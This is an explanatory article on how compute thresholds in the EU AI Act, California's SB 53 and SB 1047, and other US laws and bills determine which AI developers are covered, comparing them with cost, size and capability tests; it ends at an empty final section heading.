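# Compute thresholds in AI law: how clearly they tell companies whether they are covered

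## What a compute threshold is and why companies want to know in advance

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, written into a law, above which the developer of an AI model takes on legal duties. Lawmakers measure it as the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the process that turns data into a working model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, sets one at 10^26, as does New York's RAISE Act. The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, also uses a lower threshold of 10^23 to help decide which models are general-purpose, meaning they can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

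A numerical threshold is attractive because a developer can, in principle, work out whether the law applies before it spends money on training. Other tests, such as whether a model is dangerous or among the most advanced, require judgement, often about a model that does not exist yet. How much certainty a threshold gives depends on which computation is counted and how the law uses the total.

### An amount of arithmetic

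These models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the structure and adjusts the parameters to improve the output. Nearly all of this is arithmetic on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store fractions and very large or very small values. A single step of this arithmetic is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. SB 53 also counts operations on whole numbers.

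This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which manufacturers state in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. The chip's rating is like the car's speed, and a slow car can still go a long way. A developer therefore cannot stay under a threshold by using older chips or spreading the run over more months.

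*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives an example using the Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres a few years ago. One A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or up to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, ten chips need about a year to reach 10^23 FLOP, and a thousand chips need about a year to reach 10^25. Real training runs need more chips because chips sit idle part of the time. If they work at half their rated speed, a company needs twice as many to finish in the same time.

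*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates cover only pre-training, the long main run on a broad set of data, and leave out fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts the model afterwards. The AI Act and SB 53 both count the later training too. How compute is measured matters a good deal to a developer close to a threshold but hardly at all to one far below it.

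### Powers of ten

Legislators write compute thresholds as powers of ten partly because they are easier to read than long strings of zeros. A better reason is that a more exact figure, such as 2.7 × 10^25, would suggest a precision that no one has. Heim and Koessler describe high uncertainty about how much risk comes with any given amount of compute. They also estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, or tenfold roughly every twenty months, and argue that the exact method of measurement is not critical when growth is this fast.

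The notation makes large gaps look small, since 10^26 is ten times 10^25. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe an unnamed language model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Its developer publicly reported 370,000 hours of training on Nvidia H100 chips, from which the Commission estimates that training used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The table compares this model with the three thresholds.

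| Line | Where it matters | A100 chips running for a year at full speed | The one-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | European Commission's test for a general-purpose model | about 10 | 6.5 times over the line |
| 10^25 | AI Act's presumption about the most capable models | about 1,000 | would need about 15 times more compute |
| 10^26 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | about 10,000 | would need about 150 times more compute |

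A small commercial language model can be well above the lowest threshold and far below the others. In *Explaining frontier model*, Rijo (2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. They came from 12 developers, and the earliest was OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. Rijo adds that far fewer models are above 10^26 FLOP.

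### What it costs to be covered

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers, its term for companies that develop general-purpose AI models and place them on the market. All providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the large-scale risk that the Act ties to the most capable models, must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

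California also has two layers, set out in the archived statute, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. A "large" frontier developer, with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, review it every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models, by default every three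 months.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, scaled to severity. Amendments had lowered the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue. Such a company probably worries less about a single fine than about the staff, testing and public commitments needed to comply. It can plan for those only if it knows in advance that the law will cover it.

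Some of the duties also begin early. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. That period can start when it "becomes known" that the model will meet the requirement, which may be well before training ends. *Recital 112*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, gives the reason in the text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Training a large model takes planning, and developers allocate computing resources upfront, so they can know before the run is complete whether they will cross the threshold. The Commission's guidelines therefore tell providers to estimate their training compute before the main run starts. In California, too, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations.

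Finding out late causes other problems. A developer that has not recorded where its training data came from may be unable to reconstruct this later. The Commission accepted this for models already on the market when the duties took effect in August 2025. Their providers do not have to retrain them where past steps cannot be redone, or where information about the data is missing or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. This allowance does not cover a developer that starts a new training run today. Finding out late is worse if the model has been openly released, because protective measures may be harder to put in place once anyone can download it (Recital 112).

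California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. In making its recommendation, the department must consider how well a person can tell, before beginning to train or deploy a model, whether the law covers them. It must also aim for determinations that are simple and that outsiders can verify, which are purposes a compute threshold is meant to serve.

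### Rules and standards

Legal theorists were debating the choice between bright-line rules and standards long before anyone regulated AI. A bright-line rule, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, sets out in advance what the law requires. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves that to whoever applies it later. A driver can check compliance with the speed limit on a speedometer, but under the standard has to guess how a judge will weigh the weather, the traffic and the state of the brakes.

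The classic economic treatment is *Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992), which compares the costs of each. Rules usually cost more to create, because the lawmaker has to work out the right answer beforehand. Standards usually cost more to use, both for the people deciding how to act and for the adjudicator who judges them afterwards. When people can find out cheaply what a rule means for their plans, they are also more likely to follow it than they would be to follow a standard that gets its content only after they have acted.

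A rule is therefore most useful when many people have to apply it, because the lawmaker does the hard thinking once for all of them. This reasoning supports the 10^23 threshold, which the Commission justified by the "many actors" who have to check whether they are providers of general-purpose models and need conditions that are simple to check. The reasoning is weaker for the higher thresholds. A dozen developers were above 10^25 in mid-2025, so a regulator could have studied each of them individually. The better argument for a threshold at that level is about timing.

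The AI Act shows this because it contains both a standard and a number for the same thing. The standard is "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. To apply it before training, a developer would have to predict how good its own model will be and how good everyone else's will be by then. The Commission says it does not take the phrase to mean a fixed level. And according to *Recital 111*, on the European Commission's site, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only once the model is on the market. A developer can check the number, 10^25, without any of these forecasts, by multiplying figures from its plan for the training run.

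Any numerical threshold will cover some models that the lawmaker did not care about and miss some that it did, which lawyers call over- and underinclusiveness. For example, a model that only transcribes speech can take 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the Commission's lower threshold. A threshold can also start to miss dangerous models over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research in which such improvements are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that pace held, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years, and a model with that capability would fall below the American thresholds while being just as dangerous.

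CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, questions whether training compute is a sufficient, or even a necessary, criterion for estimating a model's risk. Heim and Koessler concede much of this, calling compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm. They argue that the threshold should be a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, and that developers' obligations to address the risks should generally depend on evaluations of the models themselves. This seems right, but it moves some of the uncertainty to a later stage, because a company that knows its model is above the threshold does not yet know what it will have to do after the closer examination.

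Kaplow also distinguishes between when a law gets its content, before or after people act, and how complicated the law is. A rule fixed in advance can still be laborious to apply. The Act's threshold is a single number, "greater than 10^25", but it applies to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training, which takes some work to establish. According to Recital 111, that amount includes generating synthetic data as well as pre-training and fine-tuning.

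### Definition, presumption, condition

A number can also do different jobs in a law, and the job affects how much a company learns from its own arithmetic.

Under SB 53, any foundation model whose training takes over 10^26 operations counts as a "frontier model". A model's capabilities and risks do not affect whether it meets this definition, so a developer cannot escape it by arguing that its model is harmless. This is the clearest test in these laws, but it still requires some judgement about what counts as a "foundation model", which must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Few developers are likely to use 10^26 operations to train a model that does not fit that description.

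*Article 51* of the AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's online edition still had this figure in July 2026. The presumption is rebuttable, so the provider may argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Even so, a provider at 3 × 10^25 knows that it has to notify and can be fairly confident that the other duties apply too. The Commission can also designate a model under 10^25 as posing systemic risk based on other criteria, including the quality of its data and the number of its users, so a provider at 9 × 10^24 knows only that the presumption does not apply to it.

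A compute threshold can also be one condition among several, so a company that can predict its compute may still not know whether it will be covered. California's heavier duties depend on both compute and revenue, which must have exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year, counting affiliates. If a company starts a run in November and releases the model in February, a different year's revenue may count at release, so it can be a large frontier developer then without having been one when the run began. The Commission's 10^23 test also requires that the model be able to generate language, or turn text into images or video. The test is only indicative. A model that meets both conditions is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that fails them can still be general-purpose if it is capable enough.

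## 2023 and 2024: the first thresholds and what a factor of ten meant

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, set the first compute threshold, at 10^26 operations. Negotiators for the EU's institutions agreed on 10^25 that December, and the AI Act became law with that figure the following year. In early 2024, a training run at the EU threshold cost about $10 million, and one at the US threshold cost about $100 million. A handful of existing models had reached the EU threshold, but none had reached the US one.

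### The American threshold

The order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The phrase refers to powerful, broad models that people could use to cause serious harm. A company had to report its current and planned training runs, who held the trained model's parameters and how it protected them, and the results of any red-team tests, in which testers try to elicit dangerous behaviour from a model. The order did not require companies to run such tests or adopt any particular safeguard, although Heim and Koessler think the reporting duty strongly pressured them to do both.

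Commerce also had to decide which models and computing clusters the duty covered, and to revise that decision regularly. Until it did, the threshold for models was 10^26 operations, except that models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences, had a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the location and total computing power of each cluster, even if they never trained a model on it. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second, for machines in a single data centre with network links of over 100 gigabits per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

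The general threshold was about as clear to companies as such a rule can be. The biological one was less clear because someone had to decide what "primarily" meant. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research by Nicole Maug and colleagues on how a developer could train on every known protein sequence and still be exempt up to 10^26, by adding enough other data that biology was no longer the main component. Heim and Koessler are also unsure whether compute is a good measure to use in biology. Data quality matters more there, and specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a low threshold could cover many developers.

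Commerce proposed rules in January 2024 for cloud companies whose foreign customers train large models, and in September it proposed rules for the developers themselves. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the federal threshold lasted less than fifteen months. The order contains no explanation for 10^26 or its other figures. State legislators in California and New York later used 10^26 too.

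### The European threshold

The AI Act's presumption carried heavier duties than the American order and applied at a threshold ten times lower. But Heim and Koessler generally advise setting higher thresholds for stricter requirements, other things being equal. They still find the Act mostly sound, because the codes of practice that fill in its duties can require less of models that turn out to be less risky.

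Recital 111 of the EU AI Act describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for a model's capabilities, and the figure as an "initial threshold" to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the number whenever it no longer reflects the state of the art, using a delegated act, which is a binding measure that amends set parts of a law. Neither passage explains why the starting figure was 10^25. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites press reports suggesting that an earlier draft may have had a threshold above 10^26. If so, the difference between the European and US thresholds may be due as much to bargaining as to any theory of risk.

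Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra about 5 × 10^25. According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model at 10^26 FLOP as of July 2024. They therefore interpret the European threshold of 10^25 as aimed at the most advanced models of the day, and the American threshold of 10^26 as aimed at more advanced systems whose abilities nobody could yet know. In their view, a regulator should choose 10^25 if it has concluded that models like GPT-4 already need oversight, and 10^26 if it believes that no existing model has worrying capabilities.

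The choice also affects how much warning companies get. Developers can tell in advance that they are approaching a threshold set above every existing model, but one set in the middle of the field covers some companies because of models they have already planned or trained. Inflection, an American start-up, was almost exactly on the European threshold. It reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for its Inflection-2 model, and the Act applies to totals "greater than" 10^25, so whether the model exceeded the threshold depends on digits that the company rounded away.

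### Ten million dollars or a hundred million

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated how much it would cost to reach each threshold. He based his estimate on the H100, then Nvidia's latest AI chip, which performs about 2,000 trillion FLOP per second in an 8-bit format that speeds up arithmetic by storing numbers compactly. He assumed that the chip achieves 40 per cent of its rated speed because of idle time. This gives 8 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 2.88 × 10^18 per hour.

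At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes 3.47 million chip-hours. Clark assumed a bulk rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of $6.94 million, then added 50% for bugs, cluster problems and "general screwups", which brought the total to $10.4 million. For 10^26 FLOP, every figure is ten times larger, and the total is $104 million. A company with 10,000 H100s would pass the European threshold after about two weeks of smooth running and the American one after a little under five months.

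Several of these inputs could easily be off by a factor of two. Nvidia's data sheet lists almost 4,000 trillion FLOP per second for the H100, but that figure relies on skipping zeros, which generally does not work in training. Using it would halve the estimated cost. Training in a 16-bit format would roughly double the cost. Clark also priced the older A100, which has no 8-bit floating-point mode, and got $119 million for 10^26 before any allowance for mishaps. Heim and Koessler, who assumed $1.80 an hour for an H100 and called that optimistic, got about $7 million and $70 million. Their figures cover only the final large training run, without staff or earlier experiments.

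Newer chips change the totals less than their speed suggests, because they also cost more to rent. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit FLOP per second. The B200 figures in the table use Clark's method and assume a rental price of $4 an hour. The figures for all three chips include Clark's allowance for mishaps.

| Chip | Assumptions | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
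|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16-bit, 60% of rated speed, $0.80 an hour | $18 million | $178 million |
| H100 | 8-bit, 40% of rated speed, $2 an hour | $10.4 million | $104 million |
| B200 | 8-bit, 40% of rated speed, $4 an hour (assumed) | $9.3 million | $93 million |

The B200 is 2.25 times as fast as the H100, so it makes the thresholds cheaper to reach only if a company can rent it for less than $4.50 an hour. Long-run trends suggest a larger fall in cost. Heim and Koessler cite a 2023 estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that pace held after Clark wrote, the two totals would have fallen to about $4 million and $42 million by the end of 2026. As computation gets cheaper, so does crossing a threshold fixed in FLOP, and companies that could not have afforded to cross it in 2024 can afford to later.

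Clark expected this to matter more in Europe. Very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but many had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French developer Mistral. Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it had anticipated. Epoch AI later estimated that training Mistral Large, the model Clark had in mind, took 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. The estimate is rough, derived from the cost of training and a cloud company's prices.

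### The case for a first filter

Compute thresholds attracted researchers largely because anyone can do the arithmetic on a planned budget. Heim and Koessler make this case, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which Lennart Heim also co-wrote, makes much the same one.

They argue first that a compute threshold is hard to game. A developer can tune a model to score lower on a particular test without making it much less capable, but if it cuts training compute while keeping the same methods, it gets a worse model. More compute also costs more money, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms without an explicit exemption. And the compute figure is available early, when a regulator can still ask a company to protect a training run against theft.

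Compute is still not a good measure of danger. Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with a model's error on its training task, that this error correlates with capabilities, and that capabilities correlate with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and the first rests on scaling laws, which are patterns in past data that could stop holding. They therefore want compute used only as a first filter. A company might still have to take some precautions straight away, but it should be able to drop them if a closer study of the model finds little risk. Other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, starts its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the site in depth.

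Improvements made after the main training run complicate the choice between 10^25 and 10^26. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that fine-tuning and similar techniques can raise capabilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* puts the top of the range at 30. Both upper figures exceed the tenfold gap between the two thresholds, so a well-tuned model at 10^25 could match an untuned one at 10^26. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could lower the threshold by "an order of magnitude or so" to allow for future techniques. This is a reasonable argument for the EU's threshold of 10^25, though there is no sign that its negotiators relied on it. They add that larger models benefit from the same techniques, so the ranking of models should change less than their absolute abilities.

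Developers can also shift compute from training to when the model is used. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that some methods improve a finished model's performance by using more compute each time it answers, so a company could train a smaller model and get similar results. It could also build several models below the threshold and combine their outputs. The article proposes pairing compute with other criteria and letting regulators update the threshold. Both changes would catch more of the models that matter, but they would make it harder for a company to tell from compute alone whether it is covered.

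### How many models, and how soon

The thresholds are fixed while training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They drew on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes a model if, for example, other researchers cite it heavily, it cost more than $1 million to train, or it has over a million monthly users. They used 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because models are added to the database some months late.

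To make their forecast, Kumar and Manning first projected the total computation available for AI. They averaged two annual growth rates, 6.3-fold from historical data and 3.4-fold from a separate forecast, giving the lower one three times the weight, and got 4.1-fold. They call this weighting subjective. Next they assigned 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. Finally they divided this training computation among models of different sizes, following past patterns. In 2023, for instance, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 per cent of training computation. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different random values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives the median number of models and, in brackets, the range that contained 90 per cent of the runs.

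| By the end of | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The median forecasts for the number of models above 10^26 are almost the same as those for 10^25 two years earlier (24 against 23, 47 against 45, and 81 against 77). On this forecast, the higher threshold gives legislators about two more years before the same number of models exceed it. This is consistent with the record so far. In Epoch AI's data, the first model above 10^26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, 23 months after GPT-4 passed 10^25.

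Kumar and Manning tested their method by "predicting" the counts for 2020 to 2023, and all the real figures fell inside their 90 per cent ranges. This seems to be weaker evidence for the forecast than they suggest, because they had built the model with data from the same years. A count from after the forecast is a better test, and it shows that the forecast was on course for at least its first few months. In June 2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above 10^25, about halfway between the forecast's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26, compared with a forecast of 3 to 11 by the end of 2025.

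The count is uncertain, however. Epoch AI lists another 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but cannot confidently rule out, so the true number in mid-2025 could have been as high as 55. Many developers publish too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI infers their models' compute from test scores. When it tried this on models with known totals, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Developers know their own totals far more accurately, but outsiders often cannot tell which side of a threshold a model is on. For example, Epoch AI's central estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, but the probable range runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the 10^26 threshold.

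Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is a separate forecast built on the same database. With the compute of the largest training run growing 4.6-fold a year, it projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. That figure falls to about 10 if investment stalls and rises to about 80 if it booms. The central projection for the start of 2030 is over 200.

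These are numbers of models, but the law covers companies. Another model from a company that is already covered adds to that company's workload but not to the number of companies covered. Kumar and Manning also warn that their totals are not a count of models under the AI Act. For example, some developers release only in China, and some released their models before the Act's duties began. In the other direction, the forecast leaves out companies that modify someone else's model, and these companies may have duties of their own.

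The factor of ten mattered a great deal to companies in mid-2025. Among the models for which Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate, only two developers, xAI and Anthropic, had one above 10^26. Saudi Aramco and Huawei each had a single model above the European threshold, at 1.1 × 10^25, and a slightly higher threshold would have left them out. A developer's compute can also grow by more than a factor of ten from one model to the next. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok-2 at 3 × 10^25, three times the European threshold and less than a third of the American one. Its successor, Grok-3, used about 15 times as much compute, which put it well above both.

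### A threshold that moves

Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold tied to the largest training run so far. If the law applied to every new model trained with compute within a factor of ten of that run, it would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with hardly any growth. The table above gives cumulative counts for the fixed thresholds, but its medians imply about 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028. A regulator with a fixed staff would prefer the steadier number.

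A threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run to date would be harder for a company to plan around. Before Grok-3, the largest run among these estimates was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5 × 10^25, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. A developer with a model at 2 × 10^25 would have been at four times the threshold in January 2025 and at less than half of it by March. Because a new record can only raise the threshold, it could take a model out of coverage but not bring one in. But the developer might already have paid for evaluations and security that the law no longer required. Whether the model was covered would also have depended on a rival's training compute, which outsiders had to estimate.

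Kumar and Manning sketch a partial fix in which the regulator sets the threshold for the next three months based on the largest existing model. Companies would again have a published number, but planning and running a large training job can easily take longer than three months. Epoch AI uses a different relative definition for its own research, counting a model as "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out. As a legal test, this would be worse for planning because a developer would need to know several competitors' compute totals on the day of release.

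The AI Act mixes the two approaches. Its threshold is a fixed number, but the standard behind it, high-impact capabilities, changes as the field advances. Heim and Koessler infer that the Commission would need to adjust the number to keep pace with the most advanced models, which in practice has meant raising it. Yet under Recital 111, the Commission should also take account of algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower it. A company planning a training run two years ahead could see that the threshold was likely to change, but not in which direction.

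## 2024 and 2025: compute compared with cost, capability and case-by-case judgement

In 2024 and 2025, legislators and researchers considered four ways besides compute thresholds to decide which developers a law covers: training cost, company size, the model's measured abilities, and a regulator's judgement of each case. A practical way to compare all these tests is to ask whether a company's lawyer could apply them before training begins.

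### Dollar cost

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million, according to the archived text, AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, argued that these amounts would exempt most smaller start-ups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

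A dollar condition protects small companies as computation gets cheaper, but it also replaces the compute threshold in deciding which models are covered. On Jack Clark's assumptions for the H100 chip, leaving out the allowance for mishaps, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in early 2024. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have met the compute condition but not the cost condition. If the computation a dollar buys kept doubling every 2.1 years, $100 million would buy about 3.6 × 10^26 operations by the end of 2026. The effective threshold would have risen by a factor of two and a half without a vote, and slightly more once the bill's yearly inflation adjustment began.

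The bill's drafters tried to make the cost knowable in advance. The developer was to use average market prices for cloud computing "at the start of training", so later price changes could not affect whether a model was covered. But someone still had to determine the average price, and a company that owned its chips would have had to estimate what the run would have cost on rented ones. The bill used the cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer". That gave an honest company some protection against a dispute over a few cents an hour, but it also made the rule depend partly on a standard, because a court might later have had to decide whether the assessment was reasonable.

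Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down fully, and write and publish a safety protocol. Whether these duties applied depended on the price on the day training began, so a company with a budget near $100 million would also have had to prepare based on a forecast.

A bill before the Massachusetts Legislature copies SB 1047's definition, including the developer's reasonable assessment of cost. Under SB 3444, a bill before the Illinois General Assembly, a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions, either more than 10^26 operations or a compute cost above $100 million. A lawyer whose client's model is well above 10^26 therefore doesn't need to work out the cost, but a lawyer whose client's model is below it still does.

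The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), which Representative Sarah Lightner introduced in June 2025, uses the cost of computing power instead of a count of operations. It defines a "large developer" as one that has developed a foundation model with at least $5 million of computing power and, within the preceding 12 months, one or more foundation models with at least $100 million in total. Because the bill adds models together, it could cover a company that trained twenty models at $5 million each. On Clark's assumptions, each model would have taken about 7 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the European threshold of 10^25.

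The Michigan test is harder to apply in advance than SB 1047's. It uses the cloud prices at the time the company used the computing power, so the company cannot calculate the final cost until after training. The 12-month window also moves, so a company's status can change from one month to the next. And the bill does not define when a company has "developed" a model, which could determine whether the company is covered if a training run began 14 months ago and ended last week.

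Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) reports that the bill had support from both parties, but it was still in a House committee in March 2026, according to LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025). If more states adopt their own definitions, developers will have to do a different calculation for each. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from an American think tank, warns about such a patchwork and proposes that states align their definitions with national and international standards.

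### The veto and the California report

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the key question was whether to base regulation on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks.

Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised models might turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous". He said this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act alone, but wanted rules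 with a firmer basis in evidence.

Newsom objected that the bill measured the wrong thing, not that its scope was unclear. He proposed no other test in his veto message, and a test based on use would be very difficult to apply before training, because the developer of a general-purpose model does not know all the uses customers will find for it, and another company often deploys it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations but much lighter duties. The weight of the duties had probably mattered at least as much as the choice of measure.

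After the veto, Newsom asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. The study was published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report sorts thresholds by whether they concern the developer, the cost of development, the model itself or its impact on the world, and it counts training compute as a kind of cost. It generally recommends choosing a threshold that matches the law's purpose, then checking how practical it is.

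Part of that check is what Bommasani and colleagues call "determination time", the point at which someone can first measure the quantity. A developer can estimate training compute from its plan, but it can evaluate the model only once it exists and observe its impact only after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that some duties make no sense if a developer learns late that they apply. For example, a legislator can hardly expect a developer to govern its training data well if it learns of that duty after deployment.

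Bommasani and colleagues also ask how hard a quantity is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. They cite research on an earlier AI policy in New York, which suggests that if companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many may conclude that it does not. SB 1047 was open to the same problem because it relied on the developer's own assessment of cost.

Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI, writing in a personal capacity, commented on a draft of the report. Their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), proposed several more considerations, including "clarity", meaning how certainly a company can predict that a regulation will affect it and how quickly regulators can clear up ambiguities. Clarity differs from determination time because a figure, such as the market price of cloud computing,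 can be available early and still be open to dispute. Arnold and Bernardo accept that who measures compute and how is unsettled, but expect order-of-magnitude differences to make it clear to most companies whether they are covered. The final report kept only the original three considerations, so it does not separately discuss how certain a company can be that it is covered.

### Company size

Company size is the easiest test to apply, because a lawyer can look up the number of employees or last year's revenue before anyone plans a training run. American law uses such tests widely. For example, businesses with ten or fewer employees are exempt from keeping certain records of work injuries.

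Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless advise against general size thresholds for AI developers. They argue that small organisations, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by measures such as headcount. A large bank or car maker that is only experimenting with AI would be over the threshold because of employees who have nothing to do with AI. Companies can therefore tell early and with certainty whether a size test covers them, but their size has little to do with the model.

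SB 53 avoids part of this problem by combining its revenue test with the compute threshold, so the law doesn't cover a bank with no model above 10^26 operations. But a small company with a very powerful model still has only the lighter duties.

### Measured capability

The most direct way to identify models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack is to test them for that ability. A law might apply to any model that scores above a set level on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to the American limit on lead in children's products, which laboratories check by testing the product itself.

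A capability test is much harder to plan around because a developer has no finished model to test until it has paid for most of the training. A toy maker, by contrast, can send one sample to a laboratory before making a million toys. The developer can train smaller models and extrapolate, since overall performance improves fairly predictably with more data and compute, but models sometimes show abilities that nobody predicted. Before training, a lawyer could therefore offer little more than an informed guess about whether the model would be covered.

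Choosing the test is also a problem. Bommasani and colleagues consider thresholds based on risk evaluations promising because they match the purpose of safety law, but note that there is no agreement yet on which evaluations to trust. They suggest that companies' own risk thresholds and testing by the American and British governments' AI institutes could help produce agreement. Arnold and Bernardo similarly regard capability as a better guide to risk than compute, but harder to measure and define, and recommend using the two together.

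A capability test can be useful for some duties even if its result comes late. A duty to restrict who can use a dangerous model can reasonably begin when the developer discovers the danger, but a duty to protect the model from theft during training has to begin earlier.

### Designation by judgement

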